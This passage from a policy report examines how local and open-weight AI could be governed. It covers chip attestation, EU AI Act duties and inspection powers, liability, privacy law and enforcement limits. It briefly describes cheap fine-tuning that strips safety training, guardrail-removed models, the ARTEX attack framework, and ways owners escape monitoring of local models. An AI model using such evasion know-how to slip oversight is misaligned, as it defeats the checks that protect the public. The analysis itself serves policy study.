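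To restrict those as well, chips would have to block unapproved software. Aarne and Petrie mention a mild version, in which governments encourage manufacturers to sell consumer AI chips that work more like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. They suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking. That might hinder someone building a secret cluster, but it would also disadvantage the open PCs that make llama.cpp and independent research possible.

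None of this is close to wide use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that FlexHEG still needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. The total would be five and a half to eight years, even for data centres, where companies replace hardware on a schedule.

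### Older machines and physical access

People would keep their existing computers, which have no guarantee processor. Supporters can argue that this matters less each year for training, since the largest models need ever more computing power and old chips fall behind. That argument is weaker for local use, because developers keep fitting better models into the same memory, so a laptop sold before the rules could run a more capable model next year than it does today. Aarne and Petrie accept that recalling existing consumer graphics chips would probably be impractical, and conclude that restricting only new ones would do little to hinder malicious users.

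An owner also has years alone with a device and can open it, whereas locks, cameras and staff protect the hardware in a data centre. AgenTEE's security claims exclude all physical attacks. Ansari warns that protections designed for data centres may not work as well in small devices, and notes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors.

Ansari replies that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tried. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. This is a reasonable standard for a few hundred large buildings, but inspectors won't visit every home to check the seals on laptops. Controlled deployment is especially exposed because, as Aarne and Petrie note, an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. Once the attacker publishes the weights, the protection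 on every other device no longer keeps the model secure.

### Dependence on the chip maker

Every scheme that relies on hardware requires people to trust whoever designed and made it. A maker could leave a flaw by accident, add a backdoor, or give in to a government that demanded one. When Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips, Apple designs both the server that supplies the evidence and the phone that checks it.

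FlexHEG's supporters propose publishing the design so that outsiders can look for weaknesses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If two groups of countries didn't trust each other, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the AI chip would work only when both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie hope this would raise the overhead only modestly, perhaps from 5% to 10% in their example.

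These are good answers for governments negotiating a treaty, which can pay for laboratories and insist on access to factories, but a person buying a phone can do neither. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip, and independent roots of trust, as in Apple's newer servers, mean that one dishonest supplier can't defeat the check alone. So far, neither is a practical way for an ordinary laptop to prove what it is running.

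### Owners' freedom and surveillance

Attestation can also lock people out of services for changing their own devices. An owner might replace the operating system to remove tracking or keep an old phone working, but a verifier could detect only that the device's measurements aren't on its list. People who unlock the bootloader on their Android phones already lose access to Gemini Nano. If banks and employers began to require attestation reports from every device, people would find it hard to refuse.

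Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that chips which only verify claims would give states no new coercive power, and that any enforced rules should need the approval of several major states. They also discuss permanently guaranteeing certain uses. Requiring several governments to agree would make it harder for one of them to use the chips against a rival, but it would protect individuals less well, because governments that disagree about most things may still agree to restrict what their citizens can do. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets an outside authority disable their chips remotely.

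The privacy risk depends partly on how much information each party receives. A detailed attestation report could reveal which programs someone uses, and a signing key unique to one laptop could let different services recognise the same person. The IETF's separation of roles helps because the password server needs only the verifier's decision, not the list of software. The verifier still sees that list, so an employee might reasonably object if the employer ran the verifier for the employee's own laptop.

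## What can the law require, and what may regulators inspect?

The law can compel people to hand over evidence that no technical scheme would get from them. A home user can refuse a bank's request for an attestation report by not using the bank, but can't refuse a search warrant so easily. But most regulation applies to people in particular roles, such as manufacturers or employers, and many people who run local models have no such role.

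The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law of this kind. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those models' providers since August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

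### Provider, deployer or neither?

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

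Suppose a software company builds an invoice agent around Alibaba's Qwen and sells it to an office. Alibaba is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the office is the deployer. If the office builds the agent itself from downloaded parts and uses it under its own name, it can be both provider and deployer.

The Act may not cover a volunteer who compresses a model, because it applies to supply "in the course of a commercial activity". That can include giving something away. A hobbyist who uploads a smaller copy of Qwen is probably not covered, but a start-up that does the same to attract customers probably is.

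An invoice agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but it could become so if the office used it to rank job applicants. Under the rules due in December 2027, anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, according to *Article 25*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the new provider access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the product's terms could leave the office to prove on its own that the hiring tool complies.

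The Omnibus also leaves a problem for downloaded models. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that puts Qwen into a hiring tool would therefore seem to need an agreement with Alibaba, even if the two have never been in contact. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to divide these responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

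### What open-source releases and private users are excused from

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited", but the exemption should still cover an ordinary open-source agent for sorting files.

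Open-weight models have a separate exemption. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and write another set for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts a provider from both requirements if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence, like the one for Meta's original LLaMA, would not qualify. A qualifying provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

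People who use AI privately have no duties as deployers under the AI Act. The exemption depends on the activity, not the device, so someone who uses a laptop to summarise family letters is exempt but becomes a deployer when using it for a client's invoices. The exemption doesn't excuse the company that made the agent, but it leaves inspectors with no deployer to question about someone's private use.

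A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 forbids AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such material, or if people can foreseeably get such material from it without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

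The ban clearly covers a website that digitally undresses people in photographs. It is less clear whether it covers a weights file on a hub, because the ban concerns AI systems and a bare file may be only a model. Someone who makes such images at home for private reasons isn't a deployer, so the ban doesn't seem to apply to them. Criminal law may apply, and the Omnibus leaves prosecutors free to use it.

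### A worked example: when does retraining make someone a provider?

The Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to decide which models need closer supervision. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor of six is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the model.

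Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3 8B, takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10^23, operations. If someone then retrains it on 500,000 tokens of their own, that takes 6 × 8 billion × 500,000, or about 2.4 × 10^16, operations.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| Training the original model | 7.2 × 10^23 |
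| One third of that, above which a modifier becomes a provider | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Indicator of a general-purpose model | 10^23 |
| Retraining on 500,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10^16 |

The original developer is therefore probably the provider of a general-purpose model, but without the extra duties for systemic risk. The person who retrained it used one ten-millionth of the compute that would make them a provider. To reach that threshold, they would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens. If the original compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, and this retraining used less than a millionth of that. Even a modifier who reached the threshold would only have to document the changes and the new training data.

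The Omnibus left the 10^25 presumption unchanged. The other two figures come from Commission guidelines, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says are not binding but form the basis for its enforcement. Some models small enough to run on a phone may fall below the lowest figure. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' examples, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

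Models that fit on a laptop will rarely trigger the systemic-risk presumption. By the same formula, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion training tokens to trigger it. Yet the best model of that size now matches one that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, regardless of its compute, and it may need that power more often as small models improve.

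Gomes argues that the one-third rule misses the changes that matter most. He cites 2024 research in which Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own retraining service, and also to an open model. Someone can therefore remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary hobbyists.

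Gomes is right that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. But a much lower compute threshold would turn thousands of people who adapt models for harmless reasons into providers, and regulators would learn little from their paperwork. A better basis for duties would be what the modifier did, such as deliberately removing safeguards and offering the result to the public. A regulator could test for that by running the published file. Compute could still determine who has to write the long documents.

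### What may European authorities inspect?

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the Commission and the member states. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. It can appoint outside experts as evaluators, after checking them for financial ties to the provider.

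The Commission can download the weights of an open model like anyone else, so these powers matter less for them. It would learn more from the training data, pre-release test results and unpublished versions. The open-source exemption may limit what it can obtain, because a provider that never had to prepare technical documentation may have little to show, although it must still cooperate with the Commission.

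Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who made the model inside it. The AI Office is solely responsible for a system if its maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model it uses. This seems to include Google's features built on Gemini Nano and Microsoft's built on Phi Silica. AI related to certain regulated products is an exception, and phones fall under EU rules on radio equipment, so the division may be less clear for a phone's assistant. National authorities supervise the software company that built its invoice agent on Qwen, as well as the office that uses it.

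The AI Office can enter a company's business premises, copy its records, question its staff, and order it to keep documents and explain its system. If a company resists, the AI Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These are strong powers over Google or Microsoft, but a company can't hand over prompts that never left its customers' phones.

National authorities can demand full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. They can get its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The Commission's own regulation lists source code and weights separately, so it's unclear whether national authorities' right to source code includes the weights.

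Authorities may be able to inspect a local system without asking the provider for access. The EU's market surveillance regulation of 2019 lets them buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. If a model comes installed on a phone, inspectors could buy the phone in a shop and study the same version other customers get. Independent researchers who tried this might break anti-circumvention law. Inspectors can't buy and reverse-engineer a cloud model in this way, and its provider could show them a better-behaved version if it recognised them. The ability to inspect the product directly is probably the most underrated advantage of local AI for regulators, though they would need skilled staff to use it.

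From December 2027, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the office used its agent to rank applicants, an inspector could therefore expect to find logs. Neither requirement applies to an agent that only summarises invoices.

### Can a regulator recall a downloaded model?

If a model breaks the rules, the Commission can ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting a system back from its deployers or disabling it.

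Alibaba could withdraw a Qwen model by deleting its own copies from hubs and asking the hubs to remove others, but it cannot recall the files already on laptops. A recall is more realistic for Gemini Nano, which Google can replace through an update.

The Commission may also temporarily block a model's release, before opening formal proceedings, if an apparent violation could cause serious damage. This is its most useful power over open weights because it's the only one that works before copies exist. But the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time. A provider must notify it within two weeks if a model meets the 10^25 threshold, but need not give any notice for a smaller model.

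Companies that build on a model may help the European Commission find problems. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel, open since July 2026, through which these companies can report suspected violations by the model's provider. A company that builds on an open model can test the weights itself, so it could send the Commission results that anyone can reproduce.

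### Security duties and liability for harm

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices, covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. It applies to ordinary commercial software, whether or not it is high-risk. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and supply security updates, usually for at least five years.

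A company that sells an agent or a runtime would have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. If an attacker can reliably take over the agent through an invoice, that vulnerability could well count as a flaw under the Act. Volunteers who publish software outside any commercial activity are exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and do not face fines. It is less clear whether a weights file counts as software under the Act, because it contains numbers rather than instructions. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies those of the AI Act.

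If an agent causes harm, the victim may be able to sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. It can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update if the product was still under its control.

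Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and purely financial losses don't count. If a defect causes an agent bought from a company to delete someone's family photographs, the owner of the photographs could claim, because the directive covers the loss of private data. If an agent leaks an office's invoices, the office would have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker or on national law.

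The directive excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a free AI agent built by volunteers can't use the directive to sue them. But if a company builds the volunteers' code into a product it sells, the company is liable if that code is defective. This seems sensible, because the company profits from the product and can test the code or insure itself. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away its model weights to attract customers to its cloud service.

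Gomes assigns this liability to deployers of modified models, which is too broad. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but only after supplying it to others or putting it into service commercially. A person who retrains a model for use at home doesn't become liable as its manufacturer.

Liability law also gives outsiders a way to get evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. A manufacturer that kept no test results could therefore have trouble defending itself.

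### Data protection at home and at work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Someone at home can let a local model index years of email, including what friends wrote about their health, without giving those friends a privacy notice or a copy of the index.

Courts have read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a woman who published details about her fellow church volunteers online. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street. Someone whose agent posts what it has inferred about a neighbour would probably fall outside the exemption too, even if all the computation happened at home.

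The exemption covers the person, not the companies that supply the tools. An agent maker that receives reports about what the agent read has to follow the GDPR for that data. If the software sends nothing back and the maker has no say in how people use it, the maker may have no GDPR duties over the data.

The household exemption doesn't cover employers. If the office worker's agent saves a note that a colleague is ill, the employer is normally responsible for it. Because the note concerns health, the employer needs a particularly strong legal reason to keep it. The colleague can ask for a copy and have the note corrected if it's wrong. A data protection authority can demand access to the personal data and to the equipment that processes it, including the laptop.

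For workplace agents, this may matter more in practice than the AI Act. It already applies, it covers an ordinary invoice agent, and it gives people a right to see the conclusions an agent has drawn about them. But the colleague has to suspect that the note exists, and the employer has to be able to find it among hundreds of laptops.

### Competition law and access to phone functions

Platform vendors can favour their own assistants by giving them functions that rivals can't use. The EU's Digital Markets Act limits this for the largest companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Apple and Google must give other companies free access to the same features of the phone's operating system that their own services use. Apple must also allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, although it still checks the apps.

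The Commission can specify what a gatekeeper has to open up. In March 2025 it gave Apple a list of iPhone features to open to other companies' devices, such as showing notifications on their watches. In January 2026 it began proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Such rules could help the owner of a locked-down phone more than a right to inspect the built-in model would, because they make it possible to use a different model.

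Wider access also gives more companies a way to read private messages. The law lets gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. A regulator that wants both competition and privacy should probably require the same permission prompts for every assistant, including the vendor's own, rather than unlimited access for all of them.

### American states and China

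Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times the compute in the example above. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

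New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

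Of the three laws, Illinois's adds the most outside scrutiny, because an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the developer publishes its model's weights, the auditor could also examine the decision to release them. But all three laws apply to developers, so they don't require an office to log what its agent does. Someone who retrains a small model at home also falls far below their thresholds.

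China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Under these rules, a phone maker that supplies an assistant must cooperate with official inspections and explain its training data and algorithms. The rules don't cover a company that uses a model only internally.

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive data such as financial accounts, so giving an on-device agent general permission to read the screen may not be enough when a banking app is open. Like the GDPR, the law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family matters.

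### When can police or a court examine a private device?

Criminal investigators can search devices that AI regulators can't. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause that the phone holds evidence of a crime. They can also search with the owner's consent or in an emergency, and the rules at the border are looser. American courts disagree about whether police can force someone to reveal a passcode.

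The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case from the Austrian town of Landeck, that police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority before accessing data on a phone. The offence need not be serious, but the search has to be proportionate. Police must also tell the owner once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

Police can often get a suspect's prompts to a cloud model from the provider, perhaps without the suspect knowing at the time, but if the model runs locally they usually need the device itself. This gives the owner more protection from secret searches and makes it harder to investigate many people at once. Once police have the device, though, they may find the prompts together with everything else on it.

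Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit can request relevant electronic files from the other side, such as an agent's transcripts, and ask to inspect the device. Courts are wary of letting an opponent search a whole laptop, and may prefer a neutral expert or a limited set of files. Someone who expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. If they delete an agent's transcripts to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume the contents were unfavourable to them.

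An employer can usually hand over a laptop it owns, although privacy or employment law may limit what the employer can search. At home, a warrant or lawsuit has to concern a particular person or dispute, so neither gives a regulator a way to check what ordinary people's local models are doing.

| Who | What can the law make them show? | To whom? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Source code, weights and internal access | European Commission | Most open models are exempt from preparing technical documentation |
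| Large frontier developer in the US | Safety framework and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | State authorities and, for frameworks, the public | Covers only the largest training runs |
| Platform vendor with its own model | Records, explanations and access to the system | AI Office or national authorities | Can't supply prompts that stayed on users' devices |
| Commercial agent maker | Documentation and data sets for a high-risk system; evidence about a defect | National authorities; courts | Fewer duties for ordinary systems |
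| Employer | Personal data, equipment and any agent logs | Data protection authorities; courts | An ordinary agent may have kept no log |
| Volunteer who publishes an altered model | Usually nothing under AI rules; relevant files in a legal case | Police or courts | Someone has to identify the volunteer |
| Home user | Relevant contents of the device | Police with legal authority; courts in a lawsuit | Requires a case that involves that person |

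## Why are rules hard to enforce across many devices, and what could work without seeing each one?

A warrant can authorize a search of one laptop, but a rule about local AI may apply to millions of them. Suppose a regulator required every invoice agent to ask its user before emailing anyone outside the company. To enforce this, someone would have to find the agents that don't ask, work out who set them up, and change the agents. Some would be on laptops that are switched off, and others would belong to people who don't want them changed.

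### Where enforcement breaks down

Detection comes first. An employer can monitor its own laptops, but a breach on a home PC may go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

Finding a breach doesn't settle who is responsible. If an invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the cause could be the model, the agent, a tool or the worker who loosened the settings. Responsibility was also disputed in the case of ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents probe computer systems for weaknesses. Criminals used it to break into banks. Its developer published a statement saying that others had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it off the code-sharing site GitHub (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

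ARTEX has been taken down, but people can still get it through altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In early November, about a month after the removal, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were offering the program to anyone who wanted it. Copies of published model weights likewise remain available after the originals are taken down.

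A permission that someone else has to honour is easier to withdraw than a file. Once the mail server stops accepting the invoice agent's password, the agent can't send email from that account, even if the laptop's owner wants it to.

Offline devices can't receive an update or a revocation. For an employer, this mostly causes a delay, which it can limit by issuing passwords that expire. But someone evading the rules can stay offline on purpose, and a local model will keep working.

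Finally, the owner may not want the rule. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models with the safety guardrails deliberately removed. Hundreds appeared after OpenAI released gpt-oss. Those counts don't show how many people use the altered models or for what, and some users may only want fewer pointless refusals.

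| Difficulty | Cooperative employer's laptops | Home user who would accept the rule | Determined evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Monitoring software finds most ordinary breaches | The user may not notice | Can hide files and encrypt the disk |
| Identifying who is responsible | The employer knows who used the laptop but may have to argue with suppliers | The owner is easy to identify, the cause less so | May be anonymous |
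| Withdrawing a model or permission | The employer can delete files and cancel passwords | The user has to hear of the problem and act | Keeps a copy, but can lose access to other people's services |
| Reaching an offline device | A delay | A delay, perhaps a long one | Can stay offline by choice |
| Facing an unwilling owner | Doesn't arise, though individual workers may resist | Doesn't arise | The main obstacle |

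Of the difficulties in enforcing rules across many devices, only the owner's unwillingness to comply is specific to evaders. A cooperative employer still faces the others, but it can manage them with ordinary tools. A rule that fails in homes can therefore still work well in offices, so its failure in homes is a poor reason to give up on it everywhere.

### Updates and random inspections, in numbers

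Suppose a platform vendor learns that a hidden line in an invoice can take over its built-in agent. The vendor sends a fix to a million devices, and 80% install it within a month. The other 200,000 still run the old version. An attacker can send the malicious invoice to everybody with almost no effort, without knowing which devices those are.

If 80% of the remaining devices updated in each later month, 40,000 would be left after two months and 8,000 after three. The real number would probably fall more slowly, because devices that miss the first month are more likely to be unsupported, to be short of storage or to have updates turned off. Delays also matter more when flaws are found faster. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery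 of flaws.

If one device in a thousand breaks a rule, an auditor who inspects devices at random needs about 3,000 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Each inspected device has a 0.999 chance of complying, so the chance that *n* of them all comply is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999). The number of inspections needed is almost the same for one million devices as for ten million.

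An auditor who inspects 3,000 of a million devices should expect to find only about three of the 1,000 that break the rule. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every breach. If they missed half, the auditor would need about 6,000 inspections. Sampling saves little work in small fleets. If one of a company's 500 laptops broke the rule, the auditor would have to inspect 475 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so the company might as well check them all automatically.

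Refusals weaken the result far more. Suppose the owners of 20,000 out of a million devices, or 2%, refuse inspection, and every device that breaks the rule is among those. The auditor could inspect 3,000 or 30,000 of the other devices and find nothing, but would learn very little about whether there were no offending devices or 20,000. An employer can prevent this by making inspection a condition of using its laptops. A government would need the power to search randomly chosen homes, but police generally need a specific suspicion before they can search one.

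### What the 2026 taxonomy concludes about home computers

Because inspecting devices is so difficult, a regulator might prefer to oversee models while people use them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the study of chips, rates 20 methods of doing this, such as counting requests, filtering output and suspending accounts. It finds that a major provider already runs the underlying technology for 15 of them. But the ratings rest on evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The paper treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in that coverage and gives no separate ratings for them.

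Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all" for an open-weight model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor, because requests on separate laptops pass through no common point. Licences for each deployment, customer identification and signed records of tool calls all become less effective when the platform is the owner's laptop. Ansari falls back on governing the chips, which is also difficult on consumer devices.

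Ansari also tests the methods against developers, operators, users and people who retrain models, each with low, medium or high resources. Of the 20 methods, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that operates its own model, largely because the state runs it outside any provider's platform. Ansari associates this ability with great resources, but anyone with a decent laptop can now run a small model without a provider seeing the requests.

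Someone who retrains a model can remove refusals from its weights, but a sandbox or mediator outside the weights still limits the model unless the same person controls that sandbox or mediator. If a worker loads a retrained model into an approved agent on a managed laptop, the employer's limits on email still apply. On a home PC, the owner controls the weights, the sandbox and the mediator, and so can remove the limits in all three.

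The individual scores are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness scores for seven methods and agreed on five, but nobody reports a similar check of how well the methods withstand adversaries. The conclusion about home computers is firmer because the software there doesn't send requests to the provider, which therefore can't count or refuse them.

### How much harm comes from open models, and from local ones?

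The best recent evidence of harm concerns hacking. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described how attackers were using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that since September the agency had seen attacks become faster, more persistent and cheaper, largely because hacking frameworks were widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are agent programs that security teams designed to test their own defences, and the resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit familiar kinds of weakness, but they search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures.

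ARTEX attracted more attention than any other framework. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used it against a cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

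This is strong evidence that cheap models help attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers ran those models locally, since companies host open-weight models too. ARTEX contains no model and connects to outside providers, including providers of closed models such as Claude and GPT. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, partly because of their low cost. A low price is at least as consistent with a hosted service as with a model on the attacker's own machine, and resold API access is certainly hosted.

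The security engineer Julien Vehent considers running models locally the most important part of the threat. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) argues that a provider's power to ban accounts "only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". This is right in principle, but the supporting cases are mixed. Google's threat researchers saw a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. No AI provider could switch those models off, but they ran on the victims' servers rather than on consumer devices. In the other case, malware used against Ukraine sent its requests to an open Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted interface, so a provider could still have blocked access.

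The lack of evidence about local misuse isn't very reassuring either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Tests do show that local models can help with harmful tasks. In *AI Goes Off the Grid*, hosted commercial models refused requests for election disinformation, while open models on a local machine complied. Such tests measure what a model will produce, not how often people ask for it or whether the result persuades anyone.

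### Should private use stay uninspected?

Some people would oppose inspecting private use even if it were easy. Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argues against such inspection in *AI Goes Off the Grid*, later published in a peer-reviewed journal as *Local AI Governance* (2025).

On this view, freedom from observation is one of the main benefits of a local model. A hosted service can record every prompt, which exposes its users to surveillance by companies and governments. It may also refuse requests so broadly that it blocks teaching or political organising. People can use an unmonitored local model to write activist material, coordinate a campaign or explore a policy without approval from a company or censor. Sokhansanj concludes that authorities could distinguish harmful from legitimate local use only by monitoring personal computers, which would be impractical and violate people's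 rights.

Even Ansari, who wants governance to cover the use of models as well as their training, considers monitoring individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Such monitoring would also affect people who never chose to use AI, since a prompt may contain a friend's letter or a patient's notes.

The same privacy also protects someone who makes sexual images of a classmate. Defenders of private use can reply that police may still search a suspect's device with a warrant, and that nobody inspects every home camera to prevent the same crime. This is a good argument against routine inspection, which would intrude on millions of people and still miss those who refused. The argument is weaker against rules for commercial software, because a regulator can buy and test the product without reading anyone's prompts.

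### Safer software for people who want it

Sokhansanj proposes protecting users with an "ethical runtime environment", an optional layer around the model that the user can configure, change or switch off. A therapist could block output that might harm a vulnerable patient, parents could set limits for a child, and a researcher doing risky work could turn on logging. The layer would also check whether someone else had tampered with the model. If the model crossed one of the user's limits, the software could shut it down unless the user expressly allowed it to continue.

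If popular runtimes came with sensible limits switched on, the many people who aren't trying to evade rules would be safer without reporting anything to anyone. Someone who downloads an agent doesn't want it to leak a folder of invoices, but is unlikely to write a security policy to prevent that.

But an owner who wants harmful output can switch the layer off. The layer would also have to recognise harmful output, and judging whether a sentence could harm a patient is much harder than checking an email address. Sokhansanj describes a direction for research and reports no trial. Microsoft's containers already handle the more mechanical part of the job by restricting access to files and networks.

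### Can communities watch and govern themselves?

Open-source projects are unusually easy to monitor, and doing so requires no access to private devices. They publish their code, bug reports, feature requests and often the data used for retraining, so outsiders can notice a dangerous project while it is still being built. Sokhansanj suggests that communities could track open-source projects and certify the responsible ones. One group of researchers has already built a system that looks for ethical violations in the public records of GitHub projects.

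ARTEX is a useful test of the idea. Within ten weeks of its release in July 2026, it had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, so observers had time to spot it. But its developer presented it as a tool for authorised security testing, a legitimate purpose, so an early warning would have required guessing who would use it. Other people kept distributing it after the developer withdrew it.

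A community may also be unwilling to police itself. Sokhansanj cites a study of an open-source deepfake project whose contributors thought the technology was inevitable and saw themselves as toolmakers with little responsibility for what users did. A hub or a bank can learn from public monitoring what to prepare for, but someone outside the community usually has to act on the warning.

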